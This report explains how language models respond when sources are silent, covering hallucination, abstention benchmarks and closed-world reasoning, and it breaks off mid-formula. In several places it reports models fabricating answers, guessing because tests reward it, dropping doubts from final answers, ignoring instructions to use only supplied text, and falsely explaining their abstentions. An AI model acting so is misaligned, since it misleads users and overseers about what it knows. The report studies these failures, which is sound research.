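# How language models answer questions on which every available source is silent

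## What it means for the sources to be silent

Sources are silent on a question when none of them contains the answer. People put such questions to large language models, which are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from text and use them to write text of their own. They may ask about a person the Bible doesn't name, a medieval town whose records burned, or a point their tenancy agreement doesn't cover. The honest reply is to say that the sources don't give an answer. Models often give a name, date or rule that has no basis in any source, which researchers call a hallucination or a fabrication. From the outside, this looks much like two other problems, in which the model never learned a fact that some book contains or the person asking assumed something untrue.

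### The name of Noah's wife

Noah's wife boards the ark in Genesis, but no verse names her. Someone asked for her name would be right to reply that Genesis does not give it, but may well be wrong to reply that the sources do not give it, because by the second century BCE Jewish writers were naming the anonymous women of Genesis.

The earliest known name for Noah's wife is Emzara, according to Bible History Daily's *Who Was Noah's Wife?* It comes from the Book of Jubilees, a Jewish retelling of Genesis from about 160 BCE. Verse 4:33, translated in Posen Library's *Emzara in Jubilees*, describes her as the daughter of Noah's uncle and dates the births of her three sons. The name also appears in the Genesis Apocryphon, one of the Dead Sea Scrolls, where Noah tells the story himself. Posen Library's *Emzara in the Genesis Apocryphon* gives the line as "I went and took Emzara his daughter as my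 wife."

In Genesis Rabbah, a later collection of rabbinic interpretation from roughly 300 to 500 CE, Rabbi Abba bar Kahana instead identifies Noah's wife as Naamah, whom Genesis mentions only as the sister of Tubal-Cain. The passage, which Sefaria's *Na'amah* reproduces, then gives the view of other rabbis that this was a different Naamah, a woman who beat a drum to draw people to idol worship. Bible History Daily reports only the first opinion, and a model trained on many such summaries could easily do the same.

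"The sources do not say" is true or false only relative to a stated source set, meaning the texts someone is asking about. For example, "the Bible never names her" is true of a Protestant or Catholic Bible but false of an Ethiopian one. Jubilees names her, and it is canonical scripture for the Ethiopian and Eritrean Orthodox Tewahedo Churches, as tips.translation.bible's *The Book of Jubilees* notes.

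In this report, sources are silent on a question when nothing in them states or implies an answer. Genesis implies that eight people were on the ark, because a reader can count Noah, his wife, three sons and three daughters-in-law. But the name of Noah's wife can't be inferred from Genesis, so the question of her name is unanswerable if Genesis is the only source. Adding Jubilees supplies a name that an ancient writer gave her, but this isn't evidence of what any historical woman was called. If the person asking hasn't said which texts they mean, the best reply is probably that Genesis leaves her unnamed, Jubilees calls her Emzara, and one rabbi in Genesis Rabbah argued for Naamah.

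### Memory, supplied text and retrieval

A model can reach its reply by three routes, and the source set is different on each.

A language model can answer from memory. Its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, retain traces of the text it was trained on. When it is given only a question, it relies on those traces alone, which researchers call closed-book answering. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) uses the example of asking who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is, without external evidence. The model may have no reliable way to tell where a remembered detail came from. Genesis, Jubilees, sermons and web pages about Noah have all shaped the same parameters, so a name it gives could have come from any of them.

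A user can also paste a passage or document into the input along with the question. If the question is "according to this passage, what was her name?", the passage is the only available source. If that passage is a chapter of Genesis and the model replies "Emzara", the answer is wrong, even though the name appears in another book.

In the third arrangement, retrieval, software searches a collection for passages that seem relevant and gives them to the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), the paper that gave the method its name, joined a model's parametric memory to a searchable index of Wikipedia that could be swapped to update the system's knowledge. Here the source set is usually the whole collection, but the model receives only the few passages that the search returned. It can truthfully report that those passages lack the answer, which is a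 much smaller claim than that the whole collection lacks it.

None of the three routes stops a model from writing a fluent answer when its sources don't contain one. Part of the reason is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word of existing text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) distinguish patterns in text from arbitrary facts. Spelling and grammar recur constantly, so a model learns them well. A person's birthday can't be inferred from other facts, but if it is missing from the training text, the model can still complete "was born on" with a correctly spelled, plausible date. In a simplified mathematical setting, they prove that the share of such facts on which a pretrained model fabricates is at least about the share that occur exactly once in its training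 text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, the model should be expected to invent answers to at least about a fifth of birthday questions.

A fact that no source states never appears in a model's training data. But a sentence like "Noah's wife was called..." has an ordinary form that usually continues with a name, so the model tends to supply one. Later stages of training work against this tendency. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the tests developers use to judge models reward guessing, because "I don't know" earns no more credit than a wrong answer and a guess is sometimes right.

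A model given a text to work from still generates its reply by the same process. Search tools rank passages by how closely they match the question, and a passage about Noah's wife entering the ark closely matches a question about her name even though it doesn't give the name. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the argument, states that its analysis of errors also applies to models that search and retrieve. The 2026 paper adds that some questions, such as those about unlisted birthdays, will remain unanswerable however good web search becomes.

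### Five situations

A factual question to a model usually falls into one of five situations, and each calls for a different honest reply.

In the simplest case, the sources contain the answer and the model has learned it. If a user asks what Noah's wife is called in Jubilees, the model should answer "Emzara" and preferably cite the verse. Declining to answer would be over-abstention.

Sometimes the sources contain the answer but the model can't recall it. Jubilees also names Noah's daughters-in-law, when each son builds a city and names it after his wife (7:14–16). Posen Library's *Noah's Daughters-in-Law* gives their names as Neelatamauk, Adataneses and Sedeqatelebab. Few people could recall those names, and a model might not either. The honest reply is "I don't know", perhaps with a suggestion of where to look. Kalai and colleagues give a modern case in the 2025 paper. They asked a model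 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai knows his own birthday, so the fault was the model's lack of knowledge, which later parts of the report discuss along with ways to measure it.

Sometimes the sources are silent and the matter stays unknown. For example, someone might want to know whether a town paid a physician in 1348, but the town's account book for that year has lost half its pages. The surviving pages mention no such payment, and no other record exists. A true answer exists in the sense that the town either paid a physician or did not, but nobody can now recover it. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) has a similar category, "epistemic unanswerability", for questions that could have a correct answer but that the evidence provided does not settle. The honest reply is that the surviving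 accounts record no payment to a physician, but are too damaged to show whether there was one.

Suppose now that the account book is complete and lists every payment the town made. It still mentions no physician, but this time the honest answer is "no". The difference is coverage, meaning how much of the question's subject matter the source set records. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question of whether any paper at a certain conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. If the official index of all the conference's titles has no such entry, the answer is no. If the top twenty results of a keyword search have no such entry, the answer is unknown, even when both lists contain exactly the same titles. Similarly, Genesis does not answer "What was the name of Noah's wife?", but the answer to "Does Genesis give her name?" is no, because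 the whole of Genesis is available to read and the name is not in it.

The remaining situation is a false premise, where the question assumes something untrue. An honest reply to "Why does Genesis call Noah's wife Emzara?" corrects the premise by pointing out that the name comes from Jubilees. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) gives another example: "Which city would hold the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't been elected?" A model that replies "I don't know" fails to correct the premise that Detroit was elected.

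A false premise can be hard to tell apart from silence in the sources. Someone who asks "What was the name of Noah's daughter?" assumes he had one, but Genesis mentions only three sons. To decide whether the premise is false or merely unsupported, one first has to judge whether Genesis lists all of Noah's children.

Researchers draw these lines in different places, which makes their results hard to compare. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) excludes questions that only a particular passage fails to answer, because more information could make them answerable, and collects questions that seemed unanswerable to anybody. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds but labels them separately, as "underspecified context" and "answer unknown". *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol,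 Bernard and Liu, 2026) groups four kinds of question as having determinate answers that the model cannot get at: questions about invented entities, events after the model's training, obscure facts, and values that the researchers withheld from a document. In this report's terms, the invented entities are false premises, the withheld values are silence in a supplied text, and the other two are model ignorance. A single score across all four does not show which of these a model handles badly.

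Several of these collections also contain questions about taste or the future, and questions too vague to answer, such as "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?" (from Amayuelas and colleagues). These raise other problems and mostly fall outside this report's subject.

### Four replies and what makes each one true

"I don't know", "nobody knows", "this text does not say" and "it did not happen" are claims about, respectively, the speaker, the whole of human knowledge, a document and the world, though they can all sound like the same modest answer. The table uses the town and its physician to show the differences. "This text" is the account book, and the question is whether the town paid a physician in 1348. In the last row, someone instead asks why the town dismissed its physician that year, when it had never employed one.

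| Situation | "I don't know" | "Nobody knows" | "This text does not say" | "It did not happen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The book records a payment and the model knows it | False | False | False | False |
| The book records a payment and the model does not know it | True | False | False | False |
| Half the book is missing and the rest mentions no payment | True | True, if no other record survives | True | Possibly true, but without support |
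| The book is complete and mentions no payment | False, for a model that has the book and knows it is complete | False | True of the entries, but it withholds the "no" they justify | True |
| The town never had a physician to dismiss | Misleading | Misleading | True, but it leaves the mistake in place | True |

A cautious-sounding model most easily goes wrong in the case in the second row. A model that has never learned of the payment would be right to answer "I don't know" but wrong to answer "the accounts do not mention one". Both replies count as abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, and includes behaviour ranging from "I can't help" to disputing the question itself. Kirichenko and colleagues define it as any response that refrains from answering directly, whether by admitting a lack of knowledge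 or by pointing out what makes the question unanswerable. These definitions are reasonable for counting how often a model holds back, but they don't address whether the reason it gives is true. For example, both would count "No ancient source names Noah's wife" as an abstention, even though the statement is false.

A statement of silence is a reply asserting that the sources do not say. It takes more to justify than "I don't know", which requires only that a model have some awareness of its own limits. A statement of silence requires knowledge of the whole source set, including any parts the model has not been shown. Şenol and colleagues describe epistemic honesty as keeping one's claims in proportion to one's justification for them. By that standard, a model that says "the contract has no such clause" after seeing two of its twenty pages has overclaimed, even if the other eighteen contain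 nothing relevant and the model is right by luck.

The choice between these replies also affects what the person asking does next. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a generic "I don't know" for hiding whether the problem lies in the question, which calls for clarification, or in the model, which calls for a search tool. When sources are silent, the reply affects whether the reader keeps looking. Someone told "nobody knows" has less reason to try a library than someone told "I don't know", and so may miss an answer in a book such as Jubilees.

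How much a reader can conclude from the statement that a text is silent depends on the kind of text. Scripture is a fixed text with centuries of later tradition around it, so a model can easily attribute to the text an answer found only in the tradition. Historical records survive only in part, and a missing entry may mean only that mice or fire destroyed the page. In law, a judge generally has to decide the case even if the statute or contract is silent, so the legal argument often begins once that silence is established.

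## Noticing that a supplied text does not contain the answer

Missing answers are easiest to study in a supplied text, because researchers can read all of it and check that the answer isn't there. Before chatbots became common, researchers were already building tests with unanswerable questions for programs that answered by copying a phrase from a paragraph. Many of those programs had trained only on questions with answers in the paragraph, so they always copied something, even when the paragraph didn't contain the answer.

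### Questions written to look answerable

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, originally encouraged models to answer every question. For version 2.0, described in *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowd workers to write 53,775 unanswerable questions. Each worker wrote up to five questions for each paragraph of a Wikipedia article. A question had to mention things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a wrong answer of the right type, such as a company's name if the question asked for a company. The workers also saw the existing answerable questions, which encouraged them to make the unanswerable ones look similar.

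One paragraph about American conservation law lists a 1929 act to conserve migratory birds, a 1937 treaty that banned hunting two kinds of whale, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph gives the treaty's date and purpose but not its name. A program that looks for the name of a law close to "1937" will find "Bald Eagle Protection Act", the wrong answer that the question's writer had in mind. To reject it, the program has to connect that name with 1940 and then determine that no other name fits. The treaty presumably had a name that other books record, so the correct response is that this paragraph doesn't give the name, rather than that nobody knows it.

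The best program that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested had an F1 score of 66.3, and people scored 89.5. F1 gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one, and full credit for abstaining on an unanswerable question. Abstaining on every question would have earned 48.9. When programs or people answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible wrong answer the worker had marked.

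A program of this type can abstain only if it has a score for "no answer" to compare with the scores of the phrases. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017) used a learned constant that the best phrase had to beat. *BERT* (2018), which introduced a widely used language model of that name, treats "no answer" as one more phrase, located at a marker in front of the text. The model represents each word $i$ as a list of numbers $T_i$ and the marker as a list $C$. In training it also learns two lists, $S$ for the start of an answer and $E$ for the end. A phrase running from word $i$ to word $j$ scores $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, where the dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding up the products. "No answer" scores $s_{null} = S \cdot C + E \cdot C$. The model answers with the best phrase only if that phrase scores more than $s_{null} + \tau$, where $\tau$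 is a threshold.

The threshold $\tau$ (tau) is the value that gives the best F1 on a set of practice questions. Suppose "Bald Eagle Protection Act" scores 7.0 and "no answer" scores 6.5. With $\tau$ at 0 the model gives the wrong answer, and with $\tau$ at 1 it abstains, though the scores are the same. The best threshold also depends on how many questions are unanswerable. In SQuAD 2.0 that is about a third of the training questions but half of the practice and test questions. A model whose threshold was tuned on those practice questions would probably abstain too often for users whose questions mostly have answers.

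BERT soon reached 83.1 on SQuAD 2.0, but part of such a score can come from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the questions. Negating a question is an easy way to make it unanswerable. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, found that 85% of SQuAD 2.0 training questions containing "n't" were unanswerable, as were 89% of those containing "never". A model can therefore learn to abstain when it sees a negative. When Sen and Saffari removed the questions and left only the paragraphs, their SQuAD-trained model still scored 49.5, almost exactly what it would get by always abstaining.

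Another shortcut is to judge whether a question is answerable by how many of its words appear in the passage. In the same experiments, fewer models recognized an unanswerable question when most of its words were in the passage. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) reports the reverse error, in which attacks based on negation made models call answerable questions unanswerable. The results fit the idea that these models find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and judge from that sentence alone.

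Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, sorted 230 of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions by hand. Only 16% asked for information that the passage might well have included but did not. Another 21% had false premises, 21% were nonsensical combinations of names, and 11% were answerable after all (Rajpurkar and colleagues put that last figure at 7% in their own sample of 100). In QuAC, whose question writers could not see the passage, Yatskar found that 71% of the unanswerable questions asked for missing information. People who already know what a text says seem to be poor at writing the questions that someone who wants to find out would ask.

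### Other ways to make a text silent

Pairing an existing question with a similar passage that should not answer it takes less work than writing unanswerable questions by hand. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared this method, using other paragraphs from the same article, with the handwritten questions in SQuAD 2.0. Their best program scored 83.0 on the dataset with swapped paragraphs and 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0. A swapped paragraph is often visibly off topic, and sometimes it does contain the answer in different words.

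Natural Questions avoids artificial wording by using real Google searches, each paired with a Wikipedia page, but a search can lack an answer for many reasons. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 unanswerable questions from this dataset and a multilingual one. Some had answers elsewhere on the web and were unanswerable only because of the page they were paired with. Others had false premises or were too badly formed to interpret. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) sampled 100 unanswerable items from Natural Questions and found that 20 were not questions, including a search for a Mariah Carey tour.

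Questions can also be labelled answerable when their texts don't contain enough information to answer them. Each question in MuSiQue comes with 20 short texts and requires combining two to four facts. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, used an automatic rater to check a sample from the part of MuSiQue that is meant to be answerable. The rater classified the texts as insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. It had been right 93% of the time on a small human-labelled set, so it probably made some mistakes here, but not enough to explain a figure that high.

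All of these datasets use Wikipedia or similar pages, which models have usually seen in training, so a model may answer from memory even when the supplied text doesn't contain the answer. *RepliQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with 17,954 newly commissioned documents of about 1,000 words each. They describe invented people, places and events, such as a ransomware attack on an invented university, so nothing a model remembers should help it answer. Other workers wrote five questions per document after reading only an automatic summary, and as a result about 20% of the questions had no answer in the full text.

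The difference was large for some models. Command R+, for example, gave about half as much of the correct answers on RepliQA as on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with Wikipedia pages. When Monteiro and colleagues removed the TriviaQA pages, the models they retested did almost as well, which suggests that these models had not needed the pages.

RepliQA has weaknesses too. The company that produced it did not keep the summaries, so nobody can check whether a summary added a detail that the document lacked. Workers earned the same for marking a question unanswerable as for searching 1,000 words and finding the answer. Monteiro and colleagues scheduled the last part for public release in June 2025, so newer models may have trained on the whole dataset.

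The remaining method takes a question that the text answers and deletes something from the text that the answer depends on. For example, a word problem that ends "How many apples does she have left?" becomes unanswerable without the sentences about buying and eating apples. Researchers then have two closely matched versions, one answerable and one not. The main risk is that the answer can still be worked out from the remaining text in a way the researchers overlooked.

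### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues brought these methods together in AbstentionBench, which has 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. It includes SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, as well as three mathematics and science tests from which they deleted everything before the final question. They sorted the questions into six kinds:

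- **Answer unknown:** no agreed answer exists, whatever further details a user gives.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue.
- **Stale:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- **Subjective:** the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- **Underspecified context:** the supplied text or problem lacks a detail that would settle the answer.
- **Underspecified intent:** the question does not make clear what the user wants.

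Underspecified context is the kind most similar to a supplied text that does not contain the answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) counts thirteen of the benchmark's partitions as this kind, more than any other.

Since models can abstain in many different ways, Kirichenko and colleagues had another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, read each reply and decide whether it was an abstention. Its decisions matched human labels 88% of the time. Its instructions, which *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces, include the correct answer to whether the model should have abstained. If the judge relies on that answer when a reply is ambiguous, models will look better than they are.

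The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Precision is the share of its abstentions that are appropriate. Suppose a model sees 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, and abstains on 60 of the unanswerable ones and 10 of the answerable ones. Its recall is 60%, and its precision is 60 out of 70, or about 86%. A model that always abstained on these questions would have perfect recall but a precision of 50%. Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall because precision was generally high.

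Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on a small set of famous unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical conversations. Models handled questions with unknown answers well and struggled with the other five kinds. Size made almost no difference across Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Models that answered more questions correctly were not reliably better at abstaining.

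In the most discussed result, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning models learn to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it was lower even on mathematics and science questions, which reasoning training targets. The reasoning models often invented the missing detail and solved the completed problem. They sometimes expressed doubt in their working but left it out of the final answer.

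Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that reasoning training makes models worse at abstaining because of how it rewards them. It typically rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, and few if any of the practice problems lack an answer. Results from Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training, partly support this explanation. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during the earlier stages, then got worse in the last one, which used verifiable rewards. But the rewards can't be the whole cause, because abstention on questions with underspecified context had already dropped sharply when the model was learning to imitate example answers, possibly because few of the examples involved missing information.

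The 24% figure also comes from only two pairs of models. The software forced both reasoning models to give a final answer after about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. Letting s1.1 use more tokens, up to that limit, improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. The same experiment with OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. More recently, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a different reward can improve abstention, so reasoning does not inevitably reduce it.

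### Results for models of 2026

*Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) tested newer models than AbstentionBench did, namely GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and used a subtler form of deletion. Its 53 puzzles, from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, each give sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations and ask the solver to translate more. In a puzzle about Pali, only one example contains *hoti*, meaning "is", so deleting that example would remove a word that two of the questions depend on.

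Majmudar and Filatova made two altered versions of each puzzle, one missing a random example and the other missing the example that the most questions depended on. They told the models to use only the examples provided and to write "N/A" where these were insufficient. Over the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained on 2, Gemini on 6 and Claude on 30. Excluding puzzles on which the same model had also abstained in the original version, the counts were 0, 2 and 21. Claude's 21 were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so it abstained about as often when the missing example mattered more.

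These numbers are counts of whole puzzles, but a deletion usually affects only some of a puzzle's questions, so they may miss a model that wrote "N/A" once and answered the rest. The test for damage is also approximate, because it treats a word as lost if its exact form appears in no other example, and a good solver can sometimes rebuild a word from its parts. By this test, 46 of the 53 puzzles had at least one example whose removal made a question unanswerable. Gemini, given the answer key and asked to judge, agreed about 33 of them.

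The models sometimes answered correctly anyway. Gemini's score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 0.70 to 0.90 after an example it had identified as essential was removed. Gemini may have memorized the answers, since the puzzles are published, though Majmudar and Filatova do not claim to have shown this. Answering from memory would break the instruction to rely on the examples, even if the answer was correct.

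Models that read images as well as text seem to have similar trouble. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three leading ones and found that, under standard prompting, they fabricated answers to nearly all the unanswerable questions. They abstained more readily when a page was missing or a question was flawed than when the evidence was present but degraded. A much stronger instruction to abstain raised the paper's measure of success from 1% to 41%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* takes this as evidence that the models register uncertainty but suppress it. Studies of the models' internal states can test this idea more directly.

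In 2026, capable models still often answered when a supplied source was insufficient, even when told to abstain. Stronger models have come out since these tests, and linguistics puzzles are an unusual kind of text, so the results are not a good estimate of how often models fabricate answers about ordinary documents.

### When retrieved passages are not enough

A system that uses retrieval faces this problem whenever its search misses the right passage. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it allows a plausible answer to the question. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient for the question of where Bob was born, but it becomes sufficient if the context adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Their rater doesn't need the correct answer to apply this definition, so a deployed system can use it too.

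Models abstained less often when they were given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this fall is welcome, because many of the passages contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient, and Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of related text makes a model more confident.

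Leading models were right 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues read through such cases and found several explanations. Some questions were yes-or-no, so a guess had an even chance of being right. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training. In other cases it had to combine what it had learned with information in the passages. For example, one question was about the role that an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played on a television series. The passages named the film's actresses but not their television roles, which the model had to supply from training. And in some cases the rater had wrongly judged the context insufficient.

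Whether these answers count as successes depends on what the user asked. Joren and colleagues wanted correct answers from any combination of passages and memory, so these answers met their standard. If the user asks what a particular document says, the same behaviour is an error, like answering "Emzara" from a chapter of Genesis that doesn't contain the name. The study also doesn't test how models handle questions that no source answers, because someone had already found an answer to every question in it.

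Abstaining whenever the rater finds the context insufficient would lose all these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the rater's judgment with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, and used a threshold on the combined score to decide when to abstain. This increased the share of correct answers by 2–10% among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models answered.

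### Finding what someone removed

If models often overlook missing information, it may be because absence is hard for them to detect at all. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this almost in isolation in *AbsenceBench*. They gave a model a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked it to list the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks used poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed code changes from GitHub.

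The scores below are F1, which here combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its listed lines that were really missing. A model that copied out the whole original would find every missing line but score poorly.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
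| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the table does not show what current models can do. Reasoning helped here, unlike in AbstentionBench, but only modestly. Turning it on for Gemini and Claude improved scores by 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens per task, nearly three times the length of the average document.

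Fu and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh the earlier parts of its input as it produces each new word. Attention matches the information needed for the next word against a "key" attached to each token of the input. A deleted line has no tokens in the edited copy, so there is no key to match. To test this, they put the placeholder "missing line" wherever they had removed something, and scores rose by 35.7% on average.

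That result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the placeholder also lets the model go straight to the marked places instead of comparing two long documents line by line. For comparison, Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of deleting them, and three models found nearly all the insertions in poems. But the inserted lines came from Harry Potter, and a sentence about Hogwarts stands out in an old poem even to a reader who never looks at the original.

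AbsenceBench also gives the model more help than most real questions about missing information do, because it supplies the complete original, which includes the missing line. A reader of the conservation paragraph has no second version that names the treaty. To conclude that the name is absent, the reader has to know what would count as an answer and find nothing in the paragraph that qualifies.

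### How much depends on the prompt

Abstention rates depend partly on how researchers prompt the model. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) describing when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision. The jump from 1% to 41% in *Knowing When Not to Answer* came from the wording of an instruction. A prompt can also lead a model to abstain on questions that the supplied text does answer.

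Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, studied this with logic problems in which the model has to say whether a conclusion is true or false, given some premises. The premises determined the answer in all 1,000 of the main problems. When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a third option, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Adding the same option to ordinary multiple-choice questions had little effect.

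Further tests varied the details of the options to find the cause. Labelling the options A, B and C or moving "Unknown" to a different position left the effect largely unchanged. Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference. Even with a meaningless option such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", abstention rates stayed within 6.2 points of the original. One model's output described using "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The presence of an extra option seems to trigger the behaviour more than its wording does.

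When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems on which they had chosen it. They conclude that the models could have answered these problems and that the abstentions show a bias. But guessing between true and false would give 50%, so a model could reach 66% by knowing about a third of the answers and guessing the rest. By this rough estimate, most of the abstentions may have reflected real uncertainty. Two other findings support this reading. The models chose "Unknown" more often on problems that needed more steps, and far more often on a separate set whose premises left the conclusion open.

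The experiment shows that an abstention rate means little without the prompt that produced it, and that models can be compared fairly only if they all had the same options and instructions. Among Gemma 4 models trained to follow instructions, the larger ones chose "Unknown" less often on these answerable problems.

Ling and colleagues also asked the three models whether they had abstained because they were incapable of solving the problem or because the problem was objectively unanswerable. The models chose the second explanation in 94.6–100% of cases. These replies were false, since every problem had an answer that followed from its premises, but the models had no option to give a third reason.

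## When silence means "no" and when it means "unknown"

A ship's passenger list should name everyone aboard, so if Anna Berg is not on it, a port official would conclude that she didn't sail. A merchant on the same ship kept a diary of the voyage, and it doesn't mention her either. Her absence from the diary is much weaker evidence that she stayed at home, because the merchant wrote only about people who caught his attention.

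### Closed and open worlds

Under what database researchers call the closed-world assumption, anything that a source neither lists nor implies is false, while under the open-world assumption it is unknown. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977; published as a book chapter in 1978) defined both assumptions for programs that answer questions from a database.

In Reiter's first example, someone who finds no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103 concludes that the flight doesn't connect the two cities. Another example has four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). The database records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If we ask who does not teach B, the answer under the open-world assumption is nobody, because no entry proves that c or d doesn't. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is c and d, as most people would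 expect. To get that answer under the open-world assumption, the school would have to enter all eight negative facts as well as the four positive ones, and in a large database the negative facts usually far outnumber the positive.

The closed-world assumption in effect adds these negative facts automatically. If $DB$ is the database, it adds

$$N = \{\, \text{not } P : P \text{ does not follow from } DB \,\}$$

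for every simple statement $P$, and then answers questions from $DB$ and $N$ together. The condition is that $P$ doesn't follow, which is stricter than not appearing. If a rule in the database has Foobar Inc. supplying all widgets, then Foobar supplies widget 1 even if nobody typed that in.

Reiter allows this only when there are "no gaps in our knowledge" of the subject. If the school didn't know whether a teaches C, it could not treat a missing entry as "no". The closed-world assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose water has damaged the passenger list, and the legible part shows only that either Anna or her sister Clara had cabin 12. Neither "Anna sailed" nor "Clara sailed" follows from that, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the list. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent database whose facts and rules never have an either-or conclusion.

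Most large collections of facts fit neither the closed-world nor the open-world assumption well. In *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) use the example of a small database that lists Marie Curie's Polish citizenship but omits her Russian and French ones. Under the closed-world assumption, we would wrongly conclude that she was never French. We couldn't even conclude that she was never Australian under the open-world assumption, and we could never answer "no" from a database that contains only positive facts.

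The usual compromise is to treat only parts of the database as complete. Someone who knows that the list of Curie's doctoral students is complete can record that, and the software can then infer that she did not supervise Louis de Broglie. If nobody has recorded whether a list is complete, the software has to guess. One common method is to assume that a list with any values has all of them, but this fails for Curie's citizenships. A count is better evidence. If a text gives the number of physics Nobel laureates as 218 and the list has 218 names, the list is probably complete.

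Readers use conversational conventions to infer whether a list in ordinary prose is complete. "Marie Curie brought her daughters Irène and Eve to school" suggests that she had only two daughters, though the sentence could still be true if she had a third. Programs trained to recognize when a text lists everything have had modest success, with F1 scores of 45–75% across five kinds of fact.

### How far a silence lowers the probability

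Both assumptions are all-or-nothing, and most sources lie somewhere between the passenger list and the merchant's diary. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, covers the whole range. Let $p$ be the probability that Anna sailed, as judged before opening the source, and let $m$ be the probability that the source would mention her if she did. Assume for now that the source never names anyone who wasn't aboard, so that silence is certain if she stayed at home. Then

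$$P(\text{sailed} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p\,(1-m)}{p\,(1-m) + (1-p)}.$$

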